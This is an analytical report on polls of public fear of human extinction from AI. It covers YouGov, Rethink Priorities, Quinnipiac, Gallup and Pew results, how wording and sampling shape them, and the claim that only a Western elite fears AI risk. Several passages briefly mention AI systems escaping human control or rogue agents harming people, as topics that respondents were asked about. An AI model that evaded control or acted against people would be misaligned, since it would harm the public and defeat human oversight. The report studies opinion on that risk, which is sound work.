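# What people in different countries think about the risk of human extinction from AI

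## Which polls bear on the claim that only a Western elite fears AI extinction?

Some researchers and technology executives believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. They worry that AI systems better than people at most intellectual work could escape human control, or that people could use such systems to make weapons such as engineered viruses. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed this CAIS statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest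 prize in computing.

Some critics trace the fear of extinction from AI to a small, privileged Western circle. Pollsters have asked the public two kinds of question that bear on this claim. An extinction question names the end of humanity, or of the human race, as the outcome. A general attitude question leaves extinction out and asks whether AI helps or harms, or whether it makes people excited or nervous.

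### The claim and its two parts

The best-known critics are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The two that matter most for the polls are transhumanism, which hopes to improve human bodies and minds with technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's summary of their paper, Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and argue that people in these movements use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

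That argument concerns people who want to build powerful AI, but Gebru extended it to people who fear such AI. When Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" in 2023, she tweeted that he had fully aligned himself with the TESCREAL bundle (People of Color in Tech, 2023). Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the academic study of existential risk, that it does not represent the values of most human beings, and that it fits the interests of elites who themselves add to the danger. They also object that the approach defines existential risk as the loss of vast amounts of future value and not as human extinction. Their complaint is about values, so a poll showing that most Indians or most Britons fear extinction would not refute it. Such a poll would count against a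 simpler claim that is easily confused with theirs, that only a Western elite fears extinction.

The simpler claim has two parts, and each needs its own evidence:

- People outside the West do not share the worry. To test this, a pollster has to put the same question to comparable samples in several countries.
- Within Western countries, only educated and well-off people worry. To test this, a pollster has to break down one country's answers by schooling and income.

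Fear of extinction from AI could be Western without being limited to an elite, as it would be if cleaners in Boston worried as much as professors there while hardly anyone in Lagos did. It could also be limited to an elite but not to the West, if professors in both cities worried and their neighbours did not.

### Fear, priority and ideals

Fearing extinction from AI, ranking it above other problems, and holding longtermist or transhumanist ideals are three different things, but people who argue about the elite claim often treat them as one. A mother can fear that AI will kill her children without having any opinion about the distant future.

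Fearing extinction from AI also doesn't mean treating it as a priority. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares or votes about. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll designed to separate salience from belief. The American magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and what their top two issues were. Because the same people answered both questions, an analyst can count those who expect catastrophe but still vote on the cost of living.

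Polls that measure fear are fairly common in the United States, and some pollsters also ask about salience, but they hardly ever ask about ideals. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* sorts questions from many countries into 37 groups by meaning, and none concerns longtermism or transhumanism. The polls can therefore show whether people outside an elite share its fear, but almost nothing about whether they share its philosophy.

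### How pollsters word the question

In one likelihood question, the British polling company YouGov asked adult American citizens how likely AI was to end humanity, and let them answer that it was impossible.

A concern question measures how worried people are. YouGov asked one, about AI causing the end of the human race, only of people who had not already answered "impossible", so that nobody had to assume AI could end humanity. Concern can differ from perceived likelihood, since people can worry about a disaster they think is improbable. The base of a percentage also matters, because the same number of people is a larger share of those asked the follow-up question than of everyone surveyed.

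*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) instead asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. A respondent who thinks AI is very dangerous, but nuclear war slightly more so, would be counted only under nuclear war. YouGov also asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes, but had people judge separately how likely AI was to cause extinction, so a respondent could treat several threats as serious.

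An unprompted question, such as "Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years?", lets people answer in their own words. Only people who think of AI on their own will name it, so the question is a stricter test than a list of possible causes, and closer to a measure of salience.

Pollsters have often asked people whether they agree with the CAIS statement. YouGov put it to 1,001 American voters in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, and a student association put it to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* records that the polling company Deltapoll put it to people in nine countries for the British government in October 2023. Agreement is hard to interpret because a single answer covers both whether the risk exists and whether governments should give it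 priority. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could sensibly agree. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. The British summary quotes the sentence without the words "from AI". If respondents saw it in that form, they had to infer from the survey's subject that it meant extinction from AI.

General attitude questions cover far more countries. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they felt concerned or excited about the growing use of AI (*How People Around the World View AI*). People who say they are concerned may be thinking of jobs, privacy, fraud or death. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* shows how much a single answer can leave out. The American company Gallup tested draft questions for a worldwide poll on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom,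 and asked whether AI made them feel "more hopeful or more worried". One Indian participant called herself 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African businessman was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but uneasy about jobs in his country. He also said, "This thing is gonna kill us", which neither "hopeful" nor "worried" would have recorded. Gallup dropped the either/or question and instead asked separately whether AI made people happy, sad or worried.

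His remark shows that the thought can come up in Johannesburg or Durban without a pollster suggesting it, something general attitude questions are bound to miss. It doesn't show how many South Africans agree with him.

### Who runs and pays for the polls

The pollsters have different funders and motives. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, commissions Gallup to run the World Risk Poll every two years. The Pew Charitable Trusts are the main funder of Pew Research Center. Ipsos, a French market-research company, publishes a yearly AI Monitor. The round used in Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) covered 32 countries. Ipsos also runs surveys for clients, and Google paid for the 21-country survey in Ipsos (2026). Gallup has partnered with Microsoft on its 2026 questions about AI.

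Rethink Priorities, the American think tank where Elsey and Moss did their polling, takes no money from candidates or party committees, but it has close ties to effective altruism, one of the seven movements in Gebru and Torres's acronym. A sceptic could fairly ask whether the wording of its questions encourages people to report fear of extinction, just as one could ask whether a technology company's survey encourages enthusiasm for AI. The best check is to compare its results with those of pollsters who have different backers and ask similar questions.

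### Who ends up in the sample

In a probability sample, nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of being picked. Lloyd’s Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) sets out how Gallup draws one where it interviews people at home:

1. Gallup divides the country by region or population size and draws 100 to 125 small areas at random. Where it has good population figures, it gives larger places a proportionally larger chance.
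2. In each area a supervisor fixes a starting address. The interviewer stands with their back to the entrance, turns right, counts three households and knocks at the third.
3. The interviewer lists everyone in the household aged 15 or over, and a computer picks one of them at random.
4. If that person refuses, the interviewer moves on to another household and may not take a more willing relative instead.

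Gallup's interviewers never choose who answers, and the sample can include people who have no phone or have never heard of ChatGPT. Where nearly everyone has a telephone, Gallup dials random numbers or draws from a representative list. In 2025 its interviewers worked face to face in 93 countries and territories and by telephone in 46.

The exception was China, where Gallup used commercial panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, and set quotas by age, gender, region and education. So even the World Risk Poll relies on volunteers with internet access in China, the largest non-Western country it covers apart from India.

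An online panel is a pool of volunteers who join in response to an advertisement or an invitation, often for small rewards, and tell the polling company their age, sex, region and schooling. For each poll, the company invites members until it has roughly the right number in each category, then weights the answers to correct the remaining imbalances. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If adults without secondary schooling make up 60% of a country but only 20% of the sample, each of their answers counts 60/20 = 3 times, and everyone else's counts 40/80 = 0.5 times.

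Weighting corrects the sample's proportions, but it can't correct the answers if the less-schooled people who joined the panel think differently from those who didn't. This may be a modest problem in a country where nearly everyone is online. Even so, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, added interviews with 200 digitally excluded adults to a sample of 4,000 to address it. The problem is much larger in India or Nigeria, where joining a panel requires a device, an affordable connection, the ability to read the survey's language and some free time. People who have all of these disproportionately live in cities and have more schooling and money than their compatriots. A villager with little schooling who does join is therefore unusual, yet weighting uses her answers to represent those of millions of others.

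Online samples are a bigger problem for a claim about elites than for most polling topics. An online poll of Nigerians comes close to a poll of the Nigerian elite, so a comparison with a cross-section of Americans can be invalid. Such a sample might make people in a poor country look either less or more worried than they are. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, but can also be more concerned about particular risks.

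For *A matter of choice*, a survey by the United Nations Development Programme, interviewers telephoned about 1,000 people in India and similar numbers in Nigeria, Pakistan and most of the other countries covered. They could reach people who own a basic phone but never go online, though not people without a phone.

Good samples are rare in this field. Dreksler and colleagues drew on AI SHARE, a database of 1,872 survey questions from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023. Of the studies whose interview method they could classify, 91% were conducted online. Of the 112 with a known sampling method, 18% used probability samples and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments.

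### Where pollsters have asked about extinction

The collection that Ready Research sorted holds 1,785 questions from 50 countries. Few of them concern extinction:

| Question group | Questions | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about extinction from AI | 3 | 1 |
| Perception of extinction risk from AI | 5 | 2 |
| Concern about extinction or catastrophic risk | 13 | 10 |
| General feelings about AI | 161 | 37 |
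| General balance of risks and benefits | 124 | 37 |

The three groups that mention extinction contain 21 questions, just over 1% of the collection. The group that covers the most countries, ten, combines extinction with lesser catastrophes. The true number of extinction questions may be somewhat higher, because the 37 groups contain only 856 of the collection's questions and the rest could include a few more.

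Part of the gap may come from how researchers search for polls. AI SHARE includes only English-language questions, so it would have missed a poll published only in Hindi or Portuguese. Dreksler and colleagues nonetheless call the Global South "starkly underrepresented" in the surveys. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of the academic literature, also found that most studies of general perceptions covered the United States, Europe and Australia, although a good number covered China, Japan, South Korea or India.

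Deltapoll's nine countries included Japan, Singapore and South Korea, so its poll can test whether the fear is confined to the West. But all nine countries are rich. In poorer countries, the available poll questions cover related concerns but don't mention extinction. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, commissioned a poll in Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the United States in August 2024. The Elders' *Existential threats* reports that it measured whether people saw AI as a "significant threat", which respondents could take to mean unemployment or cyberattacks. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that in 2026 the British firm Public First had people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and Vietnam, rank AI among their concerns for the next five years. The ranking measures how prominent AI is among people's concerns, and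 they can rank it highly because they worry about their jobs.

Gallup will put its 2026 questions to probability samples in most of the world, but those questions cover people's awareness of AI, their use of it and their feelings about it. So in Africa and South Asia, pollsters have not asked about extinction in their most representative surveys on AI.

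## How many Americans and Britons fear that AI will end humanity?

In repeated YouGov polls, slightly under half of American adults have said they are concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and the share was about the same in spring 2026 as in spring 2023. Polls that worded the question differently have produced figures from 4% to 78%. British results vary almost as widely, and in both countries the wording accounts for much of the spread.

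### YouGov's American series

YouGov began the series with two polls in April 2023. In the first, two earlier questions, one about AI overtaking human intelligence and one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", could have nudged people towards expressing concern. YouGov therefore ran a second poll that dropped the first of these questions and asked the other later. It also let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. In both polls, 46% expressed concern.

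| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023, first poll | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| April 2023, second poll | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| December 2024 | – | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

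The fall of nine or ten points after April 2023 is too large to be explained by sampling error. The recovery that YouGov (2025) reported between March and June 2025 is probably real too, though only just large enough to be confident about. The further rise to 45% in YouGov (2026) is too small to be confident about, since the last two polls each have a margin of error of about four points. It is unclear why concern dipped. The April 2023 polls came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development, and one plausible explanation is that concern faded along with the news.

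The share of Americans who are not concerned has changed more. In November 2023, 47% told YouGov (2023) that they were not very or not at all concerned, and 11% were unsure. By spring 2026, 38% were unconcerned and 18% were unsure. The net shift was mostly from being unconcerned to being unsure.

Concern had probably risen above its 2023 level by September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives had hardly changed, at 44%. The national share must therefore have risen unless moderates became much less concerned.

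People don't need much conviction to tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned". In the second poll of April 2023, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. AI ranked fifth among the nine threats that YouGov listed, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

### The warnings of September 2026 and the polls that followed

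In September 2026, several people in the AI industry gave public warnings within about a week of each other. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". The researcher also said that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Two Anthropic employees put the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years at 10%, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

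From 13 to 15 September Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for the news site Politico. It asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the upper half of the scale, and Sputnik the lower half:

| Risk that AI destroys humanity | Share | Running total |
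|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate | 26% | 63% |
| Small | 15% | 78% |
| None | 7% | – |

The remaining 15% or so gave no answer. A journalist could truthfully report from this one question that 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% of Americans see a risk. The 78% figure includes people who think AI will very probably not destroy humanity but wouldn't rule it out, a position many people who reject talk of doom could accept. The share who chose "significant" or "almost certain", 37%, is a better measure of serious fear.

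According to The Express Tribune, Public First also found that about half of respondents thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26% thought such statements were marketing meant to make the products look more powerful.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national US poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll's announcement mentioned recent warnings about "rogue AI agents", meaning AI systems that act on their own in ways nobody intended.

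On a second question, 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so by themselves. "Harm to humanity" can fall far short of extinction, so these figures are not a breakdown of the 73%. They do suggest that most Americans see human misuse of AI as a greater danger than losing control of it. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on another September poll, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

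The 73% and 78% found in September don't establish that the warnings raised concern from the spring's 45%, because neither question matches YouGov's and neither has an earlier result for comparison. An older poll suggests that much of the difference comes from wording, since it takes less to believe that AI could threaten humanity than to be concerned that it will end it. In July 2023, 76% of voters polled for the AI Policy Institute believed that AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. That is slightly more than Quinnipiac found with similar wording after three years of progress in AI and weeks of alarming news.

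Quinnipiac did ask a general question about attitudes to AI both before and after the warnings. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. Any fear the warnings caused therefore did little to change how people expected AI to affect their daily lives.

### Britain

YouGov's longest record of British opinion comes from a different question, which since 2016 has asked people to choose up to three most likely causes of human extinction. YouGov (2023) reports that 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence" in 2016, 7% in February 2022, and 17% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. AI was the only cause to gain ground since early 2022, but it was still far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

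Although more Britons came to see AI as a possible cause of human extinction over the same period, the share who expected an extinction event in their own lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%. When asked for their first thoughts about AI, 17% of Britons mentioned its apocalyptic potential, while 52% mentioned everyday effects, such as those on jobs.

Americans gave similar answers to the same question in August 2025. YouGov (2025) polled 1,128 adult citizens, of whom 16% chose AI and 55% chose nuclear war. The comparison is weaker because the polls were two years apart, but YouGov's other extinction questions match less closely between the two countries.

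YouGov ran two online surveys of 1,287 and 1,187 British adults in December 2025 and found a much larger share worried. 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned, while 20% had little or no concern. The question resembles Quinnipiac's, and the result was nearly the same. "A threat to humanity" is also vaguer than extinction, and some respondents may have been thinking of mass unemployment or a society overwhelmed by fakes.

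The British figures of 17% and 75%, from two and a half years apart, don't show a rise in fear from one to the other, because they measure different things. The first is the share of people who put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, and the second is the share who are uneasy about where AI could lead. Someone who is uneasy about AI but ranks it fourth, after nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, is included only in the second.

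Worry was still growing in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of warnings about the technology. The title refers to worry about AI's impact in general, so it doesn't show whether fear of extinction also grew.

### How wording moves the answer from 59% to 4%

Rethink Priorities asked Americans about extinction from AI in several ways in 2023:

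| Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Agree with the CAIS statement | 59% |
| Think extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Think extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Pick AI as the likeliest cause of extinction | 4% |

The last three figures come from an April 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities of 2,444 adults recruited through Prolific, an online pool of survey-takers. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how each type of person would answer, then weighted those estimates by each type's share of the population. CAIS published its statement the following month, so the 59% comes from a separate poll.

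The same person could count as worried in some rows of this table and not in others without contradicting herself. Suppose an American agrees that the AI risk should be a global priority, and puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 3% in the next ten years and 20% in the next fifty, and the chance that nuclear war does so at 25%. She might well call extinction from AI "moderately likely" within fifty years but only "slightly likely" within ten, and she would pick nuclear war as the most likely cause. She would count as worried in the first two rows but not in the last two.

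**From 59% to 22%** The CAIS statement is about what the world should do, and people want protection even against disasters they don't expect. In 2023, 62% of Britons told YouGov that the government should have realistic contingency plans for meteorites, which doesn't mean that most of them expect one, and 64% wanted plans for threats from robots and AI. People's general tendency to agree with whatever a pollster reads out probably adds a few points. Agreement with the CAIS statement also varies between polls, reaching 70% in the AI Policy Institute's poll, which surveyed registered voters through a different panel.

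Rethink Priorities found that 22% of Americans saw a moderate or greater chance of AI causing human extinction within fifty years, and 9% saw one within ten. The questions differed only in their deadline. Because the longer period includes the shorter one, about 13% of Americans saw such a chance by the 2070s but not by 2033. In the same month, YouGov asked without a deadline, and 44% of Americans said AI was very or somewhat likely to end humanity. Some of them may have been thinking of the distant future, as Rethink Priorities pointed out. The answer scale probably matters too. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", and people who chose it because they see a small but real chance might otherwise have chosen "somewhat likely".

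Later polls confirm that answers about what is "likely" are hard to interpret. In October 2025, 53% of Americans in a Yahoo/YouGov poll thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. In early June 2026, only 27% of registered voters in the poll that Jain describes thought extinction from AI likely. Belief in this risk is unlikely to have halved in eight months while YouGov's concern series was holding steady or rising. The two polls surveyed different groups and asked about different outcomes, as humanity could be "destroyed" if civilisation were ruined but some people survived.

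The lowest figure, 4%, comes from asking people to choose only one cause of human extinction. Nuclear war got 42%, and AI came last of the five specific threats, behind a pandemic at 8%. The 4% only shows how AI ranks against other threats, so AI would still come last if everyone's fear of every threat doubled. When people can name three causes, as in the American poll of August 2025, AI gets 16%. When they judge each cause separately, it gets 44%.

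Naming a cause also raises the share of people who say they are concerned. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general before naming any threat, and 43% were concerned. Later in the same survey, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific event (here, extinction by nuclear weapons) seems more probable than the broader one that includes it (extinction from any cause). Something similar may have happened in early 2026, when YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race and, a month later, 45% concerned that AI would.

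Even the way a poll describes AI can affect people's answers. In early 2023 Monmouth University described it to Americans as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities could not fully explain the difference, but thought Monmouth's description might have made people imagine something hostile.

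### What "concerned" measures

Rethink Priorities objects to the phrase "how concerned" in YouGov's main question because people's answers could reflect how likely they think AI is to end humanity, how bad that would be, how anxious they feel, or some mixture of these.

YouGov's results support the objection. In April 2023, 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Many religious people presumably expect such an end without dreading it. For AI, though, the two figures were close, with 46% concerned and 44% thinking it likely. The people who were concerned could still be different from those who thought it likely, but mixing the two measures doesn't seem to have inflated the headline number much.

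Although 46% of Americans said they were concerned about AI ending humanity, fewer worry about it in their daily lives. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried day to day about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society. Only 28% worried a fair amount or more, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. That question covers every harm from AI, including lost jobs, so the share who regularly worry about extinction must be smaller still.

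People could also be hiding their real views for fear of sounding unhinged or naive. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people are more candid about others' views than their own. The average guess was 18%, double the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Some people may have been hiding their own fear, or respondents may have overestimated other people's, and the researchers could not tell which.

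The think tank's results give little sign that its questions encouraged fear, a suspicion raised by its ties to effective altruism. It found less agreement with the CAIS statement than the AI Policy Institute's poll did. It also found a smaller share who thought extinction likely than YouGov did, though the deadlines in its questions explain part of that difference.

### Choosing a summary figure

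A fair summary has to state what each poll asked and when. In spring 2026, 45% of American adults said they were concerned that AI would end the human race, and 18% were very concerned. YouGov's series is the best guide to change over time because its wording has stayed nearly the same. Public First's September 2026 poll, in which 37% said the risk was significant or almost certain, is more useful for judging how serious people think the danger is, although it was taken in an unusually alarming week. Rethink Priorities' 22% is the clearest figure for extinction by a set date, but it dates from April 2023, before most of the public argument about AI and extinction.

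These percentages don't measure how likely people think extinction is, or how much it is on their minds. The 45% of Americans who are concerned about extinction might put its chance at 1% or at 50%. No British figure is comparable to that 45%, because YouGov's British surveys asked about a "threat to humanity" or about the three most likely causes of extinction. On the one question asked in both countries, about one in six people in each chose AI.

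## How do views of AI differ between countries?

South Korea ranks among the least worried countries in polls from both before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but the rankings of many other countries seem to have changed. In 2021, East Africans gave the most pessimistic answers about AI. In 2025 and 2026, Americans, Canadians and Australians were among the most worried, while Nigerians and Indians were among the most hopeful or least concerned. Nearly all of these polls asked about general attitudes to AI, and few polls have asked about extinction in more than one country.

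### The World Risk Poll before ChatGPT

The World Risk Poll has the widest reach of any survey that has asked about AI. In 2021 Gallup interviewed 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. Interviewers mentioned "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", then asked whether AI would "mostly help or mostly harm people in this country" in the next 20 years. The regional results below are from Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), and the net score is "help" minus "harm".

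| Region | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 57% | 13% | +44 |
| Northern/Western Europe | 48% | 27% | +21 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 43% | 26% | +17 |
| Eastern Europe | 38% | 27% | +11 |
| Southern Europe | 44% | 35% | +9 |
| Southeastern Asia | 33% | 27% | +6 |
| Central Asia | 33% | 28% | +5 |
| Middle East | 32% | 32% | 0 |
| Northern America | 33% | 34% | −1 |
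| Latin America and Caribbean | 30% | 34% | −4 |
| Southern Asia | 31% | 36% | −5 |
| Central/Western Africa | 30% | 37% | −7 |
| Northern Africa | 23% | 33% | −10 |
| Southern Africa | 24% | 37% | −13 |
| Eastern Africa | 22% | 51% | −29 |
| **World** | **39%** | **28%** | **+11** |

Pessimism was strongest in some of the poorest regions. In Tanzania, 62% expected AI to mostly cause harm, as did 57% in both Kenya and Uganda. South Korea, Japan and Finland were the most optimistic. The share expecting AI to mostly help exceeded the share expecting mostly harm by 55 percentage points in South Korea, 49 in Japan and 48 in Finland, compared with 43 in China. In the United States, 32% expected help and 34% expected harm, a balance closer to Latin America's than to Western Europe's.

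These results suggest that Westerners aren't the only people who expect AI to do harm. They don't show who feared extinction, because Gallup never mentioned it. A Kenyan who expected robots to take factory jobs and a Kenyan who expected them to kill everyone would both have answered "mostly harm". The foundation discusses biased decisions about jobs and credit, and fear of automation, as likely reasons for unease. Many respondents may have had only a vague idea of AI, since 30% of people worldwide had no opinion or didn't know, and only 29% of East Africans had used the internet in the previous month. The mention of thinking robots could also have made some people think of science fiction, as Monmouth University's description may have done in the United States.

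In the 2019 round, 47% of North Americans expected harm, compared with 34% in 2021. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study* (2020) describes North and Latin Americans as the most sceptical, with at least 40% in each region expecting harm, and concludes that people in the West generally worried more than people in the East. The share expecting harm was 11% in East Asia, 25% in Southeast Asia and 9% in China, all within four points of the 2021 figures, and the world totals also barely changed.

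The cause of the North American fall is unclear, though a change in the questionnaire may have contributed. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) shows that in 2019 Gallup asked about AI in a list with genetically modified food and nuclear power, two technologies with long histories of protest, while in 2021 it asked about AI separately. But this change applied everywhere, so it doesn't obviously explain why the North American figure fell by 13 points while Asia's barely changed. The poll also covered fewer countries in 2021 (121, down from 142), but this matters little for a region that consists of the United States and Canada. Because the fall is unexplained, the finding that the poorest regions were the most pessimistic is safer as a description of 2021 than as a lasting pattern.

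Gallup left the AI question out of the 2023 and 2025 rounds, so we can't tell how Tanzanians would answer it now. In all four rounds, Gallup asked whether climate change was a "very serious threat" to people in the respondent's country. Asking the same question about AI would have been much more useful here than asking whether it would help or harm.

### After ChatGPT, more worry in rich countries

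Pew Research Center's 2025 survey is the best replacement, because it used probability samples and interviewed people face to face in Kenya, Nigeria, India and seven other countries. People could say that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The full results in Pew Research Center (2025) also include people who gave no answer:

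| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | 1% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 2% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 10% |
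| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

India's 19% is low partly because some respondents didn't answer. Among Indians who did, 26% were mainly concerned, still only about half the American share.

Kenya seems to have gone from one of the most fearful countries in 2021 to a fairly relaxed one in 2025, but much of that change could come from the 2025 survey's "equally both" option, which the 2021 World Risk Poll didn't offer. Among Kenyans who took a side, those who expected harm outnumbered those who expected help by more than two to one in 2021, and the concerned outnumbered the excited by almost two to one in 2025. In the United States, the ratio rose from roughly one to one to five to one. The surveys asked different questions, so they can't establish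 a trend, but they suggest that the United States overtook Kenya in concern more because Americans turned against AI than because Kenyans warmed to it.

Later polls with different questions also found the most pessimism in rich countries. In June 2026, Public First published a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to GZERO Media, the United States and Canada had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria had the highest net share expecting improvement, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil. A year earlier, Pew had found Brazilians nearly as worried as Americans, but people can be uneasy about AI in their daily lives and still expect society to gain from it.

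Even within one survey, results depend on the question. Public First also measured feelings about AI, which were still slightly positive on balance among Americans, down from strongly positive two years earlier, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

Gallup and Pew each polled 37 countries and published their results within a week of each other in September 2026. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Pew found that more people expected AI to eliminate jobs than to create them. These findings are compatible, since a person can like using AI and still expect it to put people out of work. The two organisations also found similar geographic patterns. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes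 high levels of worry in Western countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes concern as "especially widespread in high-income countries".

But these questions all ask people to weigh the good in AI against the bad or to report an overall mood, and people who give hopeful answers may still have considerable fears. *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), by the consultancy GlobeScan, reports a 2025 survey in 33 countries that asked about danger alone. Among Generation Z, now in their teens and twenties, India and the United States tied for the highest share who considered the dangers of AI "very serious", at 40%. The share was 39% in Indonesia and South Africa, 34% in Kenya, 30% in the United Kingdom, 28% in Nigeria, 24% in Germany and 21% in South Korea. Young Indians are not typical of India, and "dangers" could mean deepfakes or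 lost jobs rather than extinction. Still, the large gap between India and the United States in Pew's results does not appear here, and Western countries are not consistently more or less worried than others.

### English-speaking countries and continental Europe

Views also differ within the West. For the 2026 round of its AI Monitor, Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI made them nervous and, separately, whether they made them excited. On average, 50% were nervous and 51% were excited. In North America 65% were nervous and 29% excited, while in Europe 50% were nervous and 39% excited (Ipsos, 2026). Britain was much closer to North America than to the rest of Europe, with 62% nervous and 29% excited. The share of Britons who were excited had fallen eight points in a year. Ipsos' *The British reserve* groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland,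 Australia and New Zealand as the "more anxious anglophone countries".

Pew's results support the grouping only loosely. On average, 46% of people were mainly concerned in its four English-speaking countries (the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom), compared with 37% in its nine continental European ones. But Italians were as likely to be mainly concerned as Americans, Greeks (47%) were more likely than Canadians, and Britons were as likely as Spaniards (39%). Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden account for much of the difference between the averages. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that a Mandate poll of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven European countries also found that views divided by geography rather than ideology.

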